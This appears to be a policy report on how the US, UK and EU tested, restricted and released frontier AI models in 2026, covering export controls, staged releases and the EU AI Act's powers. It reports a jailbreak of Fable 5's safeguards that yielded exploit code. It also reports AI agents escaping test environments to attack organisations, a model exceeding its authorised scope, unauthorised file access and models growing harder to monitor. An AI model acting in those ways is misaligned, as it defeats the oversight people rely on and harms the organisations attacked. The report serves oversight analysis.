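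In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI hacking abilities would become broadly available within a year, writing that "The timeline is not years, it is months." The head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate and the acting head of CISA signed the statement, which did not specifically cite secret or classified sources or methods, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. In July UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability. The two assessments are consistent, but only the British one includes a measured gap that readers can compare with other studies.

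A civilian tester's advantage over an intelligence agency depends on being allowed to publish. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June, although some results on Chinese models came out in July. A civilian tester that cannot publish is still easier for companies with foreign customers to deal with, but it loses much of its value to outside scientists.

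The two kinds of testing can also be combined. CAISI can already work in classified settings and bring in NSA specialists through TRAINS. In Britain, UK AISI and the NCSC divide the work. American agencies did something similar in October 2026, when CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly issued practices for incidents with AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes this as the first government effort of its kind. The agencies ask developers to report such incidents voluntarily to both CAISI and the NSA's unit, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

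### Can the NSA check its own standard?

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It argues that nobody outside this process has the role and expertise to catch mistakes.

The order's wording is somewhat ambiguous. It gives the director "such a determination" immediately after describing the threshold, so the phrase could mean setting the threshold, applying it to particular models, or both. A later passage has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without naming an agency. In practice the federation is probably right, because the NSA helps build the benchmark and its director makes the only decision that section 3 assigns to one person.

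Combining the two jobs is not unusual. The US road safety agency does both for cars, but its standards and test data are public, so carmakers and researchers can find errors. The NSA's standard is classified, and the officials its director must consult all work for the same administration.

Mistakes in AI testing are common enough to make outside checks worthwhile. UK AISI has given models an impossible task, and CAISI has found models that scored points by looking up solutions online. If a similar fault made the NSA's benchmark too hard, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and defenders would get no early access to it. A benchmark that was too easy would do less harm while the review is voluntary, since a developer could decline to submit its model. The harm would grow if customers or other agencies began to require the designation before doing business.

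The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The arrangement would protect the process from developers' influence, but not completely from the Pentagon's, because the Pentagon would choose the assessors and the NSA is one of its agencies. The review would also take time, though assessors could save some by checking the benchmark before any model arrives.

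The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This is the easier change to make, because the criteria could cover what an organisation does and how well it protects its systems without revealing anything about the cyber tests. Published criteria would also allow a rejected company to see whether it had been treated like its competitors.

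### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA reported a danger from frontier models in a joint statement on AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications and data secure. The Paypers reports that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they did not pose an immediate and widespread threat, but still wanted government and industry to upgrade their systems faster. They did not identify the affected cryptography.

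On the same day, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". This is compatible with the joint statement, which sounds less alarming, because a threat can be serious without being immediate. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

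Two days earlier Anthropic had published four papers with results that an unreleased Claude model had found in cryptography based on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. One paper describes a quantum method that could, in theory, weaken the mathematics behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM for sharing keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. The method's advantage appears only with keys much larger than anyone uses. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, for normal keys it needs far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical.

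These papers are probably among the discoveries the agencies meant, though the statement does not name them. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers reviewed the work and also found no practical danger to the two standards. The panel expects improved versions of the attack soon and asked NIST to prioritise standards based on more varied mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Outsiders can check the government's reassurance against the published papers, but not for any discovery that a company disclosed only to the agencies.

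The US centre did not issue the statement, and The Paypers' account does not mention the centre or NIST among those that assessed the discoveries. The centre may still have taken part, since Anthropic had shared drafts of its papers with the US government and the centre has an agreement to test the company's models. But the centre's duties include leading unclassified tests of cyber capabilities that affect national security, such as finding weaknesses in cryptography, so its absence from the public statement suggests that it was at most a minor participant.

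ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported the government's call and urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards. NIST's cryptographers, who work separately from the US centre, developed those standards. In August 2023 NIST had also joined the NSA and CISA in advising organisations how to prepare, according to the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). By contrast, NIST was absent from the December statement, though the joint practices of October 2026 show that the security agencies had not stopped publishing with it altogether.

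## April to September 2026: who decided which models were released

Government review under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary, but companies and officials restricted four major releases between April and September. The Commerce Department used a legal power to restrict Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The developers of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra seem to have decided on their own to restrict those models.

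### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in early April but did not offer it to the general public. About 200 organisations, including the US government, received it through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anthropic limited the release after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

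No law required this limit, and Anthropic chose the partners. The British institute's results, also published in April, support the company's caution, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a whole company network. But Anthropic seems to have relied mainly on its own findings, and no public evidence shows that a government test led to the limit.

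The programme was still growing when the next models arrived. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body with access to Mythos.

### The June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

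| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person can use them, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic meets Commerce officials and the National Cyber Director |
| 26 June | The department allows Mythos 5 for approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
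| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Government staff had examined the models before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous cyber abilities. UK AISI did find weaknesses, and Transformer reports that Anthropic listed several in the models' system card.

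The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday and did not describe the danger in detail. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers.

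Officials may have had a second reason. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) reports that a single unnamed person familiar with the matter told Semafor the administration acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos 5. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

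#### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argues that it was minor. It says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when its staff gave them the same work. Every model it tried could also write the same exploit code. If that is right, attackers could get the same help despite the order, since Kimi was freely available. Anthropic had an interest in this result because its product was off the market, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance on their rivals.

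The dispute depends partly on how Fable 5's filters work. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, and sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak may therefore get answers to some of these requests without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic says this is true of Amazon's technique and every other Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June.

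The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the request to an older model. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find out about it. Officials had no such scale in June. If Anthropic's comparison is correct, Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on added ability.

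#### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and kept the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the organisations as US operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed off the market for four more days. Restoring access to the less protected version first is odd if the jailbreak was the main worry, but officials may have thought it safer to start with a short list of known users.

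The letter of 30 June ended the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote in it that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was still coordinating with officials on which further partners would get Mythos 5, so the government kept some influence over access.

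### How export-control law reached an AI model

US export controls cover more than goods that leave the country. The rules distinguish four kinds of transaction:

- an export sends a product, software or technology out of the United States;
- a reexport moves it from one foreign country to another;
- an in-country transfer passes it to a new user or use within a foreign country;
- a deemed export releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

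The rule on deemed exports is the reason that Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access, even at their desks in America.

The Commerce Department can control a technology for everyone by publishing a rule. It can also send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers linked to China. Lutnick used the same kind of letter to cover all foreign persons.

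He relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

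#### Doubts about the legal basis

A customer in London who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's service and gets text back, but never receives the model's trained parameters. The department treated this as an export, but BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. Members of Congress have also proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power.

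Treating a model itself as controlled technology was also new. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 covered only model weights, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities give the military-intelligence argument some factual basis. That argument could justify keeping the models from Chinese or Russian intelligence services, but it is a weak reason for a worldwide restriction that also cuts off users such as a British hospital.

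In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency process in the 2018 act. They also asked which tests the order was based on and who had run them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

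Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department has since withdrawn the order, so a court may never rule on whether it was lawful. The department could then try the same method again. A published rule with technical thresholds would treat all developers alike, and Mayer Brown points to an existing category in the regulations that BIS could use for such a rule.

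#### Why BIS has this power and CAISI does not

Congress gave the Commerce Department authority over export controls, and the regulation Lutnick cited lets BIS impose a licence requirement. CAISI, as part of a measurement agency, can tell BIS what a model can do, but only BIS or the secretary can turn that finding into a restriction. BIS also had $122 million for enforcement alone, about twelve times CAISI's entire yearly appropriation, and was asking for $301 million.

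The separation probably helps CAISI get access to unreleased models, but after June it seems to give developers less protection. CAISI and BIS both answer to the commerce secretary, and NIST's announcement of the testing agreements does not rule out using a test result to support an export control.

### Whether the controls cut off allied governments

The controls cut off allied governments from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and at first everyone else too, including American customers. On 26 June, selected US organisations got Mythos 5 back, but allied governments did not. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the administration's approach as volatile and damaging to global safety.

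Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of it, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against depending on a single supplier. In Singapore, a member of parliament asked how the government would protect access from further US restrictions, according to the country's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026).

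The older model, Mythos Preview, was a partial exception. Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, both American, confirmed that they could still use it during the shutdown, but ENISA learned that it would not get the access it had been promised. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept access, so it is unclear whether the order required it to refuse ENISA or it did so as a precaution.

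On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had tested both new models before their launch (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She added that the models were now unavailable worldwide, but did not say whether the institute still had access. The order covered any foreign person, which on its face included the institute's staff. If the institute did lose access, it was not for long, as by late July it was running Mythos 5 in its cyber tests.

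In the same debate, a peer said that the institute had found ways round Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that some of these might have yielded instructions for dangerous substances. He said Anthropic had released the model anyway, and he wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay a launch. The minister did not dispute his account of the tests, and replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with risks in their own fields.

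### CAISI's influence on the decision

Transformer reported in July that CAISI had only a minor role in the Mythos and Fable decision. By its account, the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick signed the letters but appears to have had less influence. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do.

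Kessler gave Congress a different explanation. A member asked him about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from "our evaluation of the risks". The member then asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, and Kessler said another part of the department, CAISI, did that work.

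Kessler's answer implies that CAISI's tests supported the order. But S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no specific test or finding that he cited, and no recommendation from CAISI to restrict the models.

Anthropic's account makes that implication harder to accept. It says that CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the original safeguards, it would have given Lutnick little reason to stop the model. Both accounts could still be true if CAISI tested the old safeguards only after the order, or if officials were more worried about Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Anthropic was also reporting a government opinion that favoured it, though it did so publicly and while it still needed the department's goodwill.

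CAISI had a clearer part in ending the controls. On the Monday after the order, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and CAISI later tested the new classifier. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). But Transformer says that Bessent and Wiles were already pressing the department to reopen access, so a good test result may have made it easier to do what senior officials wanted.

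On the public evidence, Transformer is probably right about the order but may understate CAISI's role in lifting it. The department could settle this by publishing the evaluation Kessler referred to, with any dangerous details removed.

### GPT-5.6

The government put similar but milder pressure on OpenAI over its next model. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it had shown GPT-5.6's capabilities to the government in advance. At the government's request, it was releasing the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials, before the full public launch.

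The request had no stated legal basis, and OpenAI is not publicly known to have received an export-control letter. But two weeks earlier Anthropic had lost two products overnight, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. This threat probably made OpenAI less likely to refuse, although OpenAI's stated reason was that the limited release was the best path to wider availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

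OpenAI complied with the arrangement but did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". His remark suggests that officials did more than receive a list of names, and CNN described the partners as government-approved.

The administration had approved the wider release by the time Transformer published its article in July. According to Transformer, CAISI's role was as marginal here as in the Anthropic case, and OpenAI's model card listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. There is less public information about this case than about the other three. Officials cited the model's advanced capabilities, but no published test result shows why the delay was necessary or what had changed by the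 time they ended it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI itself set the main limits on GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" cyber level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. Axios reported the same day that only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's full cyber capabilities.

The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to give more users a version with looser cyber safeguards through a separate programme, Daybreak.

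OpenAI, Irregular and UK AISI had tested the model before launch. OpenAI did not connect UK AISI's findings about attacks on outside targets to the staged release. The staged release is much more clearly connected to OpenAI's own Critical rating, because its limits apply to the cyber skills that the rating measures.

The secrecy around the White House's voluntary framework makes it hard to tell what part the US government had. The White House had completed the framework a month earlier, so officials may well have reviewed Astra. If there was a review, it did not stop OpenAI from offering the model to the general public soon after the first organisations received it.

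### British access in September

In September the debate shifted from who could use a model to who could test one. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, then wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share these models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which drew on a Politico report.

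The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, not from CAISI or BIS. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Astra before their release. Either the Americans had finished with those models first, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

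It did not last long. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presents this as a reversal by Washington, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Narayan did not promise that the arrangement would be permanent, because Britain was relying on another country's technology.

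The request and its reversal affected whether an outside body with no stake in the model could look for problems before launch. Neither seems to have changed what the public could use.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company made the decision, and the report does not attribute it to a government order or test.

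The failure resembles one that UK AISI found in the previous version, which OpenAI released. The company may have learned from the British test and looked harder for the same fault, but that is a guess. It was also under outside pressure, because in the week before the report Australia's prime minister had disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

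A developer can stop its own release faster than any agency can, and it needs no legal power to do so. It can reverse that decision just as freely, and the public cannot check the tests behind either decision.

### Three effects a test can have

A test can lead a developer to fix a safeguard, restrict who gets a model, or delay or cancel the release. In the table, "documented" means a company, an official or a news report has linked the effect to the stated cause. "Inferred" means the timing or circumstances suggest a link that none of them has confirmed.

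| Case | Fix to safeguards | Limit on who gets access | Delay or refusal of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None known | Documented: Anthropic limited it to about 200 organisations because of its cyber skill. Inferred: any influence of government tests | Documented: Anthropic held back a general release for the same reason |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Documented: new classifier after Amazon's report, which CAISI then tested | Documented: Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 for listed organisations. Inferred: influence of CAISI's tests on the list | Documented: 18 days of controls after Amazon's report. Inferred: that a CAISI test supported the order |
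| GPT-5.6 | None known | Documented: small partner group at the government's request. Inferred: that a test finding prompted it | Documented: full launch delayed at the government's request. Inferred: pressure from the Anthropic case |
| GPT-6 Astra | Inferred: refusal of advanced cyber requests because of OpenAI's Critical rating | Documented: full cyber abilities only for a small group. Inferred: any influence of UK AISI's tests | Inferred: that test findings led to the short staged rollout |
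| GPT-6.1 Astra | None known | None known | Documented in a press report: OpenAI shelved the release after its own tests |

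## Legal powers in the European Union and joint tests among other institutes

The European Commission, through its AI Office, has legal powers that the British and American testing centres lack. These powers cover models such as Mythos, Fable, GPT-5.6 and Astra, but no European authority imposed any of the limits on those models. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of them, the request for information.

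### The four powers

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

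In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 91 covers information, Article 92 evaluations, Article 93 measures against a model, and Article 101 fines.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | When it needs them to check that a provider is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
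| 93 | Request compliance, risk reduction, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | When "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the provider | After a deliberate or negligent breach, a false answer, a refusal of access or failure to carry out a measure |

A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could be fined up to €600 million.

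Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given it "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not attach that condition to restricting or withdrawing a model. On the wording alone, the Commission could therefore have a model withdrawn without testing it first, though a company would probably challenge such a decision in court.

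The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the access that the Commission can ask for, including the source code, the trained parameters, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own staff have, and can have the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing. The published terms of the American and British agreements do not include such extensive access.

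### From a first suspicion to a restriction

Suppose a model on sale in Europe seems to help users break into electricity companies' computers. The AI Office might learn of this from the provider's incident report, a complaint or the press. The Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also send the Office a formal alert if a simple majority of the panel supports it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

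The Office could begin with a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the provider about its tests and safeguards. It could also skip the dialogue and request information under Article 91, with a deadline. If the answers were insufficient, it would consult the board of national representatives and order access to the model under Article 92.

AI Office staff could do the testing themselves, or the Commission could appoint independent experts. It can choose panel members directly, select experts from a list after a public call, or hire them through ordinary procurement. It must consider whether an expert has shared owners, staff or money with AI providers, or has had a contract with one in the previous twelve months, but such links do not automatically exclude anyone. The rule could be awkward to apply because many of the best outside testers work with the developers. For example, panel member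 Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, whose tests of GPT-6 Astra appear in OpenAI's system card.

If the test confirmed the danger, the provider could offer to fix it, for example with a stronger filter. The Commission could then make that commitment binding and end the matter. Otherwise, the Commission could request the fix or have the provider restrict or withdraw the model. A fine requires separate proceedings, in which the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

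All this could take months, but in an emergency the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must first make a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the European power closest to the American order against Fable 5, but it has a published procedure and a stated test of urgency.

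### What the Commission has used so far

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August, which is probably too late because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

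One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries or joined informal talks with the Office.

The Commission then became more specific about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had left their test environments and attacked other organisations.

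| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August | First requests for information |
| 11 September | A spokesman says the Commission can restrict or recall models "in extreme cases" |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 6 November | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions |
| 24 November | Both companies' replies arrive |
| Early December | Bloomberg reports plans for formal proceedings |

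*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the spokesman. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). UK AISI had found signs of this in Astra two months earlier.

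Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that her staff had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, a legal duty to report incidents won't reveal all of them.

Formal proceedings begin with a decision separate from the requests, though some newspapers called the requests an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes unnamed people as saying the Commission was planning to take that decision in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine.

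### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The planned cases depend on the disputed question of whether the Act covers the summer's attacks, which happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, have warned that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected.

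The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing but argued that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Article 55 of the Act gives this argument some support because it requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use.

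A court may have to decide, but the Commission's case looks stronger for a model that was already on sale in Europe when the test went wrong, since its provider then had duties under the Act. It looks weaker for a model the company had never released. If any accident outside the laboratory could cancel the exemption for such a model, the exemption would mean little.

The unsettled limits of the exemption also affect pre-deployment evaluation. Article 92 does not mention unreleased models, although the EU's headline powers seem to allow testing before release and *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes them that way. Until a court or the Commission settles those limits, the Office may have to rely on cooperation for early access, as the British and American centres do.

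### The code of practice

The EU published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it after wide consultation, and signing is voluntary. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show how they do so.

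Article 55 of the Act requires providers of very capable models to carry out evaluations and simulated attacks but does not specify who must do the testing, although Virkkunen told ECO that the Act obliges providers to use outside experts. The code goes further and requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff.

The code lets a signatory skip the outside test in two main cases, when the model is similar to one it has already shown to be acceptably safe, or when it has looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and found none. The exception for similar models could become a large gap, because developers release new versions often and make the initial judgement about whether two versions are alike. UK AISI's results for the two versions of Mythos Preview, published a month apart, show how much a new version can change.

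### Staff, contractors and access

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, while later news reports gave the number as 125. The staff included over 40 people in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The size of that unit matters more for testing than the total. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but UK AISI has far more technical staff and no rules to enforce.

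The Office is adding to this in several ways:

- the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, who serve for two years and mostly have other jobs;
- a lead scientific adviser on testing;
- contractors, hired through a tender for technical help with AI safety that includes a separate contract for evaluating agents;
- its own secure test environments, which it was still building in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

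Benifei and other critics want far more staff and technical expertise. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three research and advocacy groups point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example on computing power and test results.

The EU has also had difficulty getting access to models. It took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). UK AISI has had earlier access to several models without any legal power. If the White House asked companies to withhold models from the AI Office, as it did with UK AISI in September, a company under a European order to give access would have to choose between annoying its own government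 and risking a European fine.

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI companies' laboratories. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access alone would not be enough, because developers would still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Lena wants developers to disclose these decisions in a common public format. That would be cheaper than an inspection team and would help the Office's small staff choose which models they should themselves test.

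The Office probably has enough staff to build a case from documents, and with contractors it could evaluate a few models a year. It does not seem able to test every frontier model before release, even if the Act allowed it.

### Seven smaller institutes

The other national institutes are more like the British one than the AI Office, but most are much smaller. The table shows their position at the end of 2025.

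| Country | Parent body | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Guides to evaluation and simulated attacks; coordination between ministries |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | Testing, research and support for the country's AI law |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with the media and technology regulator | Testing methods, especially across languages |
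| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Funding research; government research projects |
| France | Defence and security secretariat under the prime minister, with the economy ministry | Coordinating existing public laboratories and the cybersecurity agency |
| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | A network of universities working on deepfakes, bias and other local problems |
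| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced in November 2025 to test models and advise regulators |

None of the seven institutes could require a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and none had announced regular pre-release tests like those in Britain and the United States. Japan's institute had come closest by signing a memorandum on evaluation methods with Anthropic in October 2025, although the announcement included no promise of early access to particular models. Most of the institutes therefore work with open-weight models or products already on sale.

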